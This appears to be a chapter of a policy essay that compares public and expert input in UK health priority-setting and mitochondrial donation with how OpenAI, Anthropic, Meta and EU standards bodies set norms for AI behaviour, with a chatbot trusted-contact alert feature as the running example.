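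NICE set its own rules for judging whether a treatment was good value, which Charlton (2021) describes in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*. It normally judged a treatment to be good value if it cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In 2009 it effectively raised the limit to £50,000 for drugs that add at least three months to the lives of people expected to live less than two years. In 2017 it set a limit of £100,000 for certain very rare diseases, rising to £300,000 for the largest benefits, although its 2008 principles had said it should evaluate drugs for rare conditions like any others. *NICE and Fair?*, an earlier study by Charlton, traces the same shift from general principles developed with the public to formal rules.

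When a panel says that severity matters, it answers a question about aims. Raising the limit from £30,000 to £50,000 is a trade-off, because other patients lose care to pay for it. The institution made that choice with little public guidance on the amount.

The committees also required stronger evidence for some treatments than for others. In 2017 one committee rejected a weight-loss drug with an estimated cost of £23,750 per QALY, within the usual range, because the estimate was uncertain and a very large number of people might take the drug for years. In 2019 another approved cerliponase alfa, a treatment for a rare and fatal disease of young children, while calling its cost-effectiveness "highly uncertain." Both decisions are defensible, since a mistake about the weight-loss drug could have cost the NHS a great deal and the children had no other effective treatment. A council that never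 saw individual cases could hardly raise such judgments about how bad each mistake would be. *Exorcising the positivist ghost in the priority-setting machine* (2021) argues that the phrase "social value judgment" oversimplifies NICE's work, which is closer to practical reasoning about what to do.

### What NICE had to explain

NICE modeled its procedures on "accountability for reasonableness," a framework by Norman Daniels and James Sabin. Under this framework, an institution should publish its decisions and the reasons for them, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, let people challenge decisions, and have some means of enforcing these three conditions.

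One of NICE's rules let outsiders check this. NICE had to explain publicly whenever one of its committees judged that a treatment costing less than £20,000 per QALY was poor value, or that one costing more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY was good value.

NICE explained its general rules much less fully than its verdicts on particular drugs. Charlton found no clear rationale for the £20,000 to £30,000 range in either the 2008 principles or the shorter set that replaced them in January 2020. The new document omitted the end-of-life rule and gave no reason for favoring very rare diseases. By Charlton's count, passages on the substance of NICE's decisions fell from 50 to 32 percent of the text, while passages on procedure rose from 15 to 45 percent. Commercial secrecy could also limit what NICE disclosed about a particular drug. For example, NICE did not publish the estimated cost per QALY of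 cerliponase alfa, so outsiders could not check that it was under the limit.

By 2020 the Council was no longer active. Haslam, then NICE's chair, said in 2016 that NICE was using the 2014 report to update its principles, but *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* finds no evidence that the Council had met since 2015. The Council's successor, NICE Listens, runs a separate project for each topic, which NICE describes as a more flexible way to do a similar job. The first two projects, on health inequalities and environmental sustainability, each took about five months.

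A later project dealt with the severity modifier, the extra weight that NICE now gives to health gains for severely ill people. The Social Agency, which ran the project's four workshops, says the main challenge was making such a technical topic accessible. The project brought lay people closer to the weights than asking them whether severity matters would have. But a group recruited for one topic is poorly placed to return two years later to ask what happened to its advice.

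### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the intended mother's nuclear DNA into a donor egg that has healthy mitochondria, before or after fertilization. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children. Affected women could already have healthy children by using an unaltered donor egg, but mitochondrial donation also gives them a genetic link to the child.

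The UK became the first country to legalize the techniques explicitly, after several bodies had examined different questions. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics, organized the safety reviews and a public dialogue. Civil Service Quarterly's *Public dialogue solving an ethical dilemma* (2015) describes how the dialogue informed the HFEA's advice to the government, which then drafted regulations for Parliament. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, examined the ethics on its own initiative.

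| Stage | Who set the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reviews by an HFEA expert panel, 2011 to 2016 | The health secretary | No sign in 2014 that the techniques were unsafe; restricted use recommended in 2016 |
| Nuffield Council's ethics report, 2012 | The Council itself | Ethical to use, if safe and effective enough |
| Public dialogue, 2012 | Two government ministers | General support, if safe enough and regulated |
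| Consultation on draft regulations, 2014 | The government | The government kept its position on the key issues |
| Vote in Parliament, 2015 | The government | Legal under license |
| Licensing, from December 2016 | Parliament | The HFEA decides on each clinic and each patient |

None of these bodies took up the question of how safe was safe enough. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Novel techniques for the prevention of mitochondrial DNA disorders* approved the techniques on condition that they were "adequately proven to be acceptably safe and effective," and left others to judge when that was so. The HFEA's chair, Lisa Jardine, reported much the same attitude among the public. She said that people with concerns about safety "trust the scientific experts and the regulator to know when it is appropriate" to offer the treatment (quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Three-Parent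 Children in UK Possible After HFEA Report*, 2013). The expert panel noted in the HFEA's *Third scientific review* that somebody also needed to consider issues "other than purely scientific," and pointed to the Nuffield Council.

This was a case of inductive risk. Someone who sees little value in a genetic link, given that donor eggs are available, will want stronger evidence of safety than someone who values the link highly, so the panel had to take a side. In the HFEA's *Scientific review* (2016), the panel considered the danger that a few faulty mitochondria might be carried over and multiply. It could have advised waiting until scientists understood this better, but it thought that "too cautious, especially when the need is real." That was reasonable, but it was a value judgment made by a panel consisting entirely of technical experts.

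A committee of the US National Academies looked at the same techniques and recommended implanting only male embryos at first, since men don't pass on their mitochondria. The British panel had rejected that restriction because it would require an extra test on fragile embryos and halve the number available. The two groups seem to have disagreed more about how much to worry about changes that later generations inherit than about the biology.

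The panel's wording also mattered. In 2014 it reported that the evidence did not suggest the techniques were unsafe. It could have written, just as truthfully, that it had not seen enough evidence to be certain they were safe, and members of Parliament would probably have taken that as advice to wait.

The reviews were also less independent of each other than the table suggests. Two doctors, Peter Braude and Frances Flinter, sat on both the HFEA's panel and the Nuffield Council's six-member working group. One of the Nuffield Council's three funders, the Wellcome Trust, was putting £4.4 million into a research center that would develop the techniques. These ties make the agreement between the two bodies weaker evidence than it looks, though they don't show bias.

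The public dialogue had five parts. About 30 people took part in workshops in each of three cities, 979 answered a representative survey, 1,836 filled in an open questionnaire and 92 came to public meetings. The smallest part was a focus group of seven patients and relatives, the people with most at stake. Watermeyer and Rowe (2013), in *Evaluation of the project*, judged the dialogue a success overall. They rated the workshops highly but thought that imprecise questions had weakened the surveys. In Cardiff, some participants doubted that anything they said would affect the decision.

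When the government later consulted on the details of its regulations, four out of five respondents said only whether they supported or opposed mitochondrial donation itself. In a statement recorded in Hansard (2014), the official record of Parliament, the minister acknowledged this and set out which provisions the government would keep. Opponents did not get their way, but the government had to account for its decision publicly to Parliament, which could still vote the regulations down. The episode also shows a difficulty with taking questions in sequence, since most respondents did not share the government's view that the principle was settled.

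### NHS Citizen

NHS Citizen was an attempt to design a deliberative system for NHS England, a new body with an appointed board and a legal duty to involve the public. *Designing Democratic Innovations as Deliberative Systems* (Boswell, Dean and Smith, 2019) describes the plan, which four outside organizations drew up. A stage called Discover would pick up concerns from existing conversations, online and elsewhere. In Gather, anyone could raise an issue and discuss it. A citizens' jury would choose the most important issues, and twice a year an Assembly of 250 people would discuss them with the board, which would also explain what it had done about the previous Assembly's issues.

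The jury was not yet running at the time of the first Assembly, so NHS England's staff chose topics close to the board's own priorities, and the board was delighted. The next agenda came from the public, and board members faced hard questions about matters outside their business plan. Some disliked having to answer for themselves in such an unpredictable setting. Then the project's main executive supporter left. The designers had relied on short-term grants, and the money gradually stopped. NHS Citizen closed less than three years after it began, in what one designer called "some bizarre non-ending ending," and nobody had to justify the decision in public.

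The project did draw the board's attention to the care of transgender patients and to mental health treatment. Boswell and colleagues could not interview its critics inside NHS England, so their account of the board's views comes mostly from people who wanted the project to continue. The critics may have had a point, since much of what the public raised was outside NHS England's powers. The designers hoped that other health bodies would take up those issues, but those bodies had not commissioned the project and had little reason to join in.

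The division of labor also caused trouble. Patient activists had done much of the early work, and many were angry to learn that randomly chosen citizens would pick the issues and fill the Assembly. Some argued that only people who had been through an illness such as cancer knew how the service really worked. The designers compromised by mixing the two groups, which left it unclear whether the Assembly spoke for patients or for the public. Mansbridge and her co-authors want to judge a deliberative system partly as a whole, but these activists judged this one by the stage that excluded them.

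### What carries over to AI

The gap in the mitochondrial case could easily recur with the trusted contact. A citizens' panel might support alerts "if they are accurate enough," and clinicians might report no evidence of harm, leaving an engineer to decide when to launch. It would be better for a group of lay people and experts to decide that openly together. Suppose a pilot sent 500 alerts and none did serious harm. The true rate of serious harm could still plausibly be as high as 0.6 percent. After 5,000 alerts without serious harm, that upper limit would fall to 0.06 percent. The group would have to weigh the extra assurance against the people whom alerts might have helped in the meantime.

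NICE's rule about explaining departures would also work well for AI companies. A company could publish a limit, such as 30 needless alerts for each additional person identified, and give its reasons whenever it exceeded the limit or stopped well short of it. NICE's later history suggests also keeping a public list of exceptions. Otherwise, staff could adjust the detector for years while the model specification stayed the same.

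AI companies have no outside authority that makes them answer for their choices, as some of the health bodies did. Ministers had to tell Parliament what they had done with the consultation, but nobody can require the same of an AI company that has only promised to listen. Even a legal duty did not keep NHS Citizen going, because the board it made uncomfortable also funded it. An advisory council appointed by a company, as OpenAI's was, could lose its funding in the same way. A company could reduce that risk by giving an independent trustee several years of funding at the start and by committing to publish its reasons if it ended the arrangement early.

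Almost six years passed between the request for the first safety review of mitochondrial donation and the first applications for licenses, while AI companies replace their models within months. This difference in speed is less of a problem than it seems, because a new model changes the detector's error rates much more than it changes how people weigh a needless alert against a missed crisis. A standing limit, like NICE's range, could therefore outlast many models. The company would measure the errors again after each update and return to the panel only if they exceeded the limit. It could also reasonably start with less evidence, because a faulty feature is easier to switch off than an inherited genetic change, although the company can't take back a message already sent to someone's father.

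NICE consulted the British public because the same population used the health service and paid for it. That reason is the hardest part of its approach to transfer to chatbots, whose users in different countries share neither a health service nor a legal system. Where attempting suicide is a crime, an alert might lead to a prosecution, and a limit chosen by a panel in London would do little to reassure users there. A company could set a minimum for everyone, such as no alert without the user's earlier consent, and let national panels choose the rest. Cost is not much of an obstacle. One contract for a NICE Listens dialogue was worth £131,180, and at that price panels in 20 countries would cost about £2.6 million.

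## What AI companies did with public input and expert advice

OpenAI has consulted both the public and experts about how ChatGPT should behave. In 2025 it asked people in many countries to judge replies that its Model Spec covers, and soon afterward it appointed a council of specialists on well-being. The two groups seemed to disagree about whether the chatbot should write erotica for adults. OpenAI did not have to follow either group.

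### What OpenAI asked the public

In February 2025, when it released an expanded Model Spec, OpenAI said it wanted much broader public input in the future and had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a study of about the same size. About a third of the participants lived in the United States and the rest in 18 other countries. All had to read English but could explain their answers in their own language.

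Each participant saw between 5 and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, which the researchers had chosen because people could reasonably disagree about the best reply. For each request, the participant ranked four replies, explained the ranking, and could write down what a good reply should do or avoid. The older model GPT-4o had produced one of the replies, and the researchers had generated the other three to represent different opinions about how to answer. Participants did not have to read the Model Spec. This format suits lay people well, because someone who doesn't know what a rule about "objectivity" should say can still tell which of four answers about universal basic income they prefer.

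*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the same study. In one, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants wanted the chatbot to warn the manager about the legal risks and challenge the stereotype, and on average they opposed helping the manager do this even legally. They agreed less about a request for the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary, and another was to include the Islamic context.

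OpenAI compared the participants' rankings with its Model Spec by having GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the document. The model agreed with the participants about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

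The significance of the 80 percent figure is hard to judge. If agreement means putting two replies in the same order, a model that guessed at random would score 50 percent. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had earlier trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. The model may therefore have ranked replies that people tend to like higher regardless of what the Model Spec says, which would make the Model Spec look closer to public opinion than it is. The Model Spec also leaves a lot of room for interpretation. OpenAI gives the example of the rule that the model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which could support several different rankings. The figure therefore depends on how one model interpreted the Model Spec, and another model might produce a different figure.

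The participants' written criteria are in some ways more informative than their rankings because they include reasons. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). After removing unusable material, Hitzig and colleagues had 986 requests with about 15,000 criteria. They published the full set, including conflicting criteria, and a shorter set of up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request. They acknowledge that the shorter set often reflects the dominant views among the participants. A company that used only this set would miss disagreements like the one about Senegal, much as Collective Constitutional AI lost the statements on which its two groups differed.

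In a follow-up, 982 people ranked new replies to 140 of the requests. Scores based on the criteria predicted an individual's choice between two replies a little over 60 percent of the time, and the group's average order about 75 percent of the time. The test was demanding because the replies to each request were all versions of the same popular answer. Even so, the difference between the two figures suggests that public criteria can predict a group's average preferences fairly well and still predict an individual user's preferences poorly.

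### How rankings became rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning participants' rankings of four replies into proposed changes to the Model Spec. In the first, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes, and kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the participants' answers and wrote proposals, and a language model then checked whether the participants' written explanations supported those proposals.

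The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. For example, the researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. Such signs are relevant to the trusted contact because a person in danger may never mention suicide outright. But one person can't read a much larger survey that closely, and the main attraction of the automated method is that it can handle surveys of that size.

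Neither method let the participants see the result. OpenAI concedes that it did not check its final proposals with them and so may have misread what they wanted. It could have checked fairly easily, since 685 of the original participants returned to rank more replies in the follow-up described in *CoVal*. OpenAI could have added a few questions about whether they recognized their own views in the proposed rules.

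OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications, which improve the wording but fit the existing principles, and changes of principle. It was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority in the Model Spec, especially rules that only the company can set. This caution is reasonable because these rules guard against the worst harms and a mistake in them affects everybody. But users can already change many of the lower-ranking defaults by asking, so the public had more influence over norms that people can switch off than over those they can't.

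OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. Staff weighed the participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way and practical constraints, such as whether a model could reliably tell what a user intends. They also considered dangers that don't show up when people compare single replies. The research team revised the proposals during the reviews. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention any participant or outside expert taking part at this stage.

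Two summaries of the study, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe what happened to three proposals.

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever its subject | Adopted | Clarifies an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
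| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Fits what OpenAI already intended, but needs more research and safeguards |

The first of these clarified an ambiguous rule. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content," and a reader could take "general" to rule out a speech about a particular politician. The participants helped expose this ambiguity, although they had never seen the rule. The new wording makes clear that only the audience has to be general, and it keeps the ban on exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

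OpenAI had a good reason to hesitate on tailored political content. A participant who compares four versions of a letter to young voters has no reason to think about what happens if someone sends a million such letters, each adapted to its reader. OpenAI's restrictions on campaigning ban individualized or segmented campaign messages even if a human checks them before they are sent. But experts can explain the danger of mass manipulation to people, and OpenAI said that more consequential changes needed more deliberation and expert input. It could have described the danger to some of the participants and asked them again. Their second answer would have been a much better guide to the trade-off than their first.

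### The council and adult mode

A large share of the participants supported the proposal on erotica. However, as OpenAI points out, they did not consider children's safety or whether users might become emotionally reliant on the chatbot. In effect, they were judging whether adults should be able to have such material if they want it, which is a question about aims.

The plan cannot have come from their answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* covered the idea when OpenAI released the Model Spec of February 2025, half a year before it published the study. At most, the survey gave OpenAI another reason to do what it already wanted to do.

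OpenAI announced its council in October 2025 in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), which lists members who study young people's use of social media, child development, and technology for treating depression and anxiety, along with a former pediatrician who had run a health foundation. OpenAI had informally consulted many of them before the announcement. It had asked individual members which parental controls to build first and how to notify parents whose teenager seemed to be in distress, and their comments shaped the tone of the messages.

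Clinicians and psychologists are well placed to give that kind of help. But OpenAI also wanted the council to help define healthy interactions with AI, and some of the council's first discussions were about what well-being consists of. Both questions are partly about what people should aim for. A psychologist can say whether long conversations with a chatbot tend to make people lonelier, but whether an evening spent that way is a bad one depends on what a person wants from life. OpenAI did not hand over any of these decisions, writing, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

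Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. Altman replied to critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) and compared the policy to the treatment of R-rated films. This is a respectable answer to the aims question, and it agrees with what many survey participants wanted. But OpenAI, though unelected, must still decide how strictly to check users' ages and what an erotic chatbot must refuse to write.

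The company briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members opposed it unanimously. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users unhealthily dependent emotionally and that minors would get around the age checks. One member referred to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach." OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead anyway.

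The experts and the public disagreed less than their verdicts suggest. The council's main objections were predictions about dependence and minors. The study hadn't asked the survey participants for predictions about either. A person could consistently believe that adults should be free to read erotica and that this product, with these age checks, would do too much damage. To find out how many participants would have taken that view, OpenAI would have had to show them the council's predictions and repeat the question. Some would no doubt have kept their first answer, and they would have had a real disagreement with the council.

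The prediction about minors looked well founded. At times, OpenAI's software had wrongly classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million minors who used the chatbot each week. OpenAI had told Fortune (2025) that the chatbot would treat users as under 18 whenever it couldn't confidently confirm their age, but this doesn't protect a 15-year-old whom the software confidently classifies as an adult.

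A stricter check would let fewer minors through but force more adults to prove their age, perhaps by handing over an identity document. This is the same kind of choice as setting the alert threshold, and the survey could have asked the public how much inconvenience and loss of privacy adults should accept to keep minors out.

### Why the company shelved it

In early March 2026, OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely but said it was still coming. It wanted to work on other products first, and it acknowledged that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay. Later that month it stopped development. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, which relies on the Financial Times, says the company wanted to wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, and that there had been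 talk of scrapping the project.

The council's objections may not have been what made OpenAI retreat, since OpenAI kept to its plan for about two months after the council objected in January. Employees also worried about compulsive use and asked whether the project fitted the company's mission, and investors thought the likely return was too small for the risk. The product wasn't ready either. Besides the trouble with age checks, OpenAI had difficulty removing references to bestiality and incest, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). Axios attributes the retreat largely to money, since OpenAI was turning toward business customers, who pay reliably and have no use for an erotic chatbot.

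Any one of these might have been enough. The council's warning may also have had an indirect effect by giving employees and investors a better argument, but the published accounts don't show whether it did. A clearer test would be a product that worked well and was likely to make money, but that the council unanimously opposed. Outsiders learned of the objection in this case from a newspaper, but they would see how much the council's advice counts if OpenAI dropped such a product or published its reasons for overruling the council.

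OpenAI has not revived the plan so far, but it has not abandoned it either. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the plan had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. In August 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a stricter mode for teenagers, in which it tries to enroll all young users automatically, according to *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026). Like the plan for adult content, this mode depends on estimating users' ages. If the estimates improve, one of the council's two main objections will weaken, but the one about emotional dependence will remain.

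### Who shaped the trusted contact

OpenAI announced its trusted contact feature in February 2026, while adult mode was still scheduled for release. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says adult users would be able to name someone to be notified when the user "may need additional support." The company was working on the feature with its council and a network of physicians. The announcement mentions no survey, citizens' panel or other public deliberation about the feature.

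The 2025 survey could not have filled the gap. It asked people to compare written replies, and an alert to a user's sister is not a reply. The survey was also meant to improve the Model Spec, which OpenAI says describes the model and leaves out much of the product around it, such as monitoring and policy enforcement. An alert system belongs at least partly to that surrounding product. A company could therefore consult the public well on its model specification without ever asking about one of the most intrusive things its chatbot does.

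ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users when OpenAI announced the feature, so the choice of alert threshold matters a great deal. If one in 100 users named a contact and the invented error rates from the earlier example applied, the strict setting would send about 9,000 needless alerts a week and the sensitive one about 90,000. The sensitive setting would also identify about 2,700 more people in serious danger each week.

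OpenAI's legal position also pushes it toward treating a missed crisis as far worse than a needless alert, even if the company never thinks of it in these terms. A family that loses someone after the software misses a crisis may well sue, while a user whose brother received an embarrassing and pointless message probably won't. The same announcement reports that a California court had combined a number of lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into a single proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. The public might also think a miss is far worse, but the lawsuits are not evidence that it does. An outside panel that sets the ratio would at least not be defending itself against such lawsuits.

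### The Model Spec of October 2026

By 2026, some OpenAI researchers were writing on the company's alignment blog that choosing values for AI "requires societal deliberation and collective input" (OpenAI). In October, the company reorganized its Model Spec around five values. Neither Newsroom America nor Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions a survey, panel or expert council that helped choose them. Constantin does report that OpenAI published the text and then asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it strikes.

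OpenAI says it has made many changes since the first version in response to public feedback, including comments on its forms and published criticism. But the people who comment on a long technical document are a small and unusual group, and a company that asks for objections is still free to decide which ones to answer. With little extra effort, it could publish the main objections and its replies, as the minister did in Parliament after the consultation on mitochondrial donation.

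Some of the changes deserved a public argument. Mowshowitz points out that the instructions to love humanity and to be curious no longer have their own sections. OpenAI presented this as retiring detailed style guidance, but he replies that loving humanity is not a matter of style. He is right to object to the label, whether or not the old sections did much good, because it makes a choice about values look like editing. Experts made the same kind of mistake in the earlier example of staff who read private conversations to make alerts more accurate.

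Another change lets users explicitly override the rule about controlling side effects, such as an AI agent deleting files it did not need to touch. The rule previously had the highest level of authority. Mowshowitz regrets the change but cites an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Lay people would struggle to check that claim, so specialists could reasonably check it and report what the change would allow. The public could then decide whether that is acceptable.

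The new text is also relevant to the trusted contact. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes instructs the model to consider what a person might want on reflection, but not to act as though they had already chosen it. A user in crisis who begs the chatbot not to tell anyone might be grateful a month later that it told someone. Under this principle, the chatbot could remind the user of that possibility, but could not treat expected gratitude as permission. The user's earlier choice of a contact and the value of minimizing harm might also count. The document names everything at stake but does not settle which consideration should prevail.

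OpenAI usually tries to describe behavior no more than about three months ahead of what its models already do, so a citizens' panel that took six months would be more useful advising on the balance between values than on the wording of those descriptions.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic wrote its 2026 constitution in much the same way. Its staff were the main authors and made the final decisions, but they asked outside experts for comments. The company has said it expects to keep consulting people in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology. Such experts are useful reviewers for a document that relies on reasons because they can find the weak ones.

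Anthropic also asked several Claude models for feedback, which is harder to classify. If a model misreads a sentence, there is a problem with the drafting, which is useful to know before training the next model. The model's answers are much weaker evidence about which values to adopt, because they depend on how Anthropic trained it.

Lay people have had a small but traceable influence on Anthropic's documents. After the Collective Constitutional AI trial, the company added one principle based on public input, respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution it used for its Claude 3 models in 2024. In a later survey, it asked 81,000 users about their hopes for AI, not about principles for Claude.

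*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes projects like these for letting people provide input but giving them no power over the final model. This is accurate about who holds the power, but the projects did have some influence. Anthropic's principle on disability and OpenAI's clearer rule on political content both came out of public consultations. In each case the company chose which suggestions to accept, and it probably chose these partly because they were easy to accept.

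Besides running its Community Forums, Meta has collected people's preferences in a form that developers can train models on directly. Its Community Alignment dataset holds more than 200,000 choices between pairs of replies, made by over 3,000 people in five countries, according to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives a figure of 15,000 participants, possibly because it includes people who only took part in related research. The same paper treats the dataset as one of several attempts to correct the demographic bias of earlier datasets.

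Training on choices like these skips the drafting stage, which avoids the risk that a drafter distorts what people wanted. But it also leaves users without a written rule they can read and argue with, as they can with OpenAI's rule on political content. The norm exists only as a tendency in 200,000 choices, and the company still decides whose choices to collect and how much weight they get in training. A written rule seems indispensable for a norm such as the trusted contact, where people need to know beforehand what the chatbot may reveal.

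In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, held group discussions with 44 people from communities that AI developers seldom hear from, and drew out norms for how a chatbot should behave. A group that small can't show what most users want, but it can raise considerations that the designers of a large survey didn't think to ask about.

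## What standards bodies and safety institutes are asked to decide

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all kept final control over their own norms. Standards committees and government safety institutes are the main expert bodies outside the companies that could limit that control. Officially, neither decides how much risk the public should bear, but some of their work is hard to finish without doing so.

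### How a standard gets legal force

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, which rates people's trustworthiness by how they behave. Most of its rules concern high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Companies that sell these systems must manage the risks, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The act gives few details about what these requirements mean in practice. Most of these companies will assess their own compliance, so it matters a lot who supplies the details.

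In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described how harmonised standards for the AI Act are made. The Commission requests a standard from CEN and CENELEC, two private organizations whose members are national standards bodies. Those bodies appoint experts, who draft the text in working groups and try to reach consensus. Anyone in a member country can comment on the finished draft during a public enquiry, and the national bodies normally vote on it afterward. Commission officials then check the text against the act and, if satisfied, publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

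From then on, the law presumes that a company following the standard complies with the part of the act that the standard covers. A company may comply another way, but it must then show that its method is good enough, so most companies will probably follow the standard. The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it recognized an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Commission officials attend the drafting meetings to explain the act, but they don't write the text and cannot change technical content that fits the law.

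### What the committee had finished by late 2026

The committee responsible for AI, JTC 21, dates from 2021. By late 2026, apparently only one of its standards gave companies this legal presumption. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a quality management framework covering governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life cycle. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, and it took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert.

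| Standard | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | In legal force since October 2026 |
| Risk management | Draft sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Enquiry from May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| Trustworthiness, part 1 | Enquiry from May 2026, publication planned for May 2027 |

The dates for the last two come from catalog entries for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. The committee split the trustworthiness standard because some topics were further along than others. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce, lists human oversight, transparency and logging as the more advanced topics. Accuracy and robustness had fallen behind.

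According to a fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 under development. Many of the 18 are background reports or adopted international standards, which create no presumption of compliance. One sets out the competence that professional AI ethicists should have, so the committee has begun to define who counts as a trained expert on values.

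The Commission had wanted the requested standards in 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC introduced an exceptional measure to speed up the work, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, they can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. The public can still object in that case, but too late to change the text that companies will use first.

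EU legislators have since postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation, which has been in force since July 27. The extra time makes the shortcut harder to defend, at least for drafts that affect people's rights.

### Where the value judgments end up

Critics worried early on that this arrangement would hand political choices to engineers. In 2021, when the act was still a draft, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the real rule-making would take place in standards bodies, which had little experience with fundamental rights. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, gives examples of the trade-offs these bodies might have to decide. Under the act, the risk that remains after a company has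 taken precautions must be "acceptable," so the bodies might have to decide how much risk is acceptable and how much bias a system may have.

The definition of risk in one proposed standard contained a value judgment. Large technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI. That standard defines risk as risk to the organization, whereas the act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. An expert who worked on both sets of standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit. The Commission found the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote its own after a dispute that delayed the start of the work by more than a year. A lay panel would probably have missed the problem, but people who knew the act could spot it, mainly because legislators had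 already decided whose risks count.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out that the act doesn't define an appropriate level of accuracy and that European standards bodies typically avoid hard normative questions. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards includes two criteria that are hard to meet together. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and it should avoid interpreting the law. If drafters required a detector to find 90 percent of people in danger, they would be interpreting the word "appropriate." If they only required the company to pick a suitable percentage and document it, the company could choose arbitrarily.

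Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to specify processes more than results, which makes results harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, added that a company can meet every requirement and still sell a harmful system.

Critics complain that standards committees make value judgments without any authority to do so, but also that they avoid such judgments and leave them to the company. In a 2024 article, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt tried to answer both complaints by arguing that standards should require companies to test their systems, document the results and publish them, so that people with more legitimacy can make the ethical choices locally. They called this "ethical disclosure by default."

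The trusted contact may not count as high-risk under the act, but it shows how such a standard could work. The committee would specify how to measure missed crises and needless alerts, the company would have to publish both figures for every setting it considered, and someone else would choose the setting.

It is less clear who would act on figures for a chatbot's missed crises and needless alerts. A hospital can study the figures for a diagnostic system and refuse to buy it, but a chatbot user can only leave. Publishing the figures would achieve little unless a panel or regulator had the power to act on them. A standards committee would still have to decide what companies must disclose. If companies had to publish missed crises but not needless alerts, they would come under pressure to reduce only the misses.

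### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources and found 143 people who appeared to be involved in JTC 21. Of these, 55 percent worked for companies (54 people) or consultancies (24), 16 percent came from universities and think tanks, and 9 percent came from civil society. The Commission instead cites a March 2025 questionnaire, sent out by a group within the committee, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

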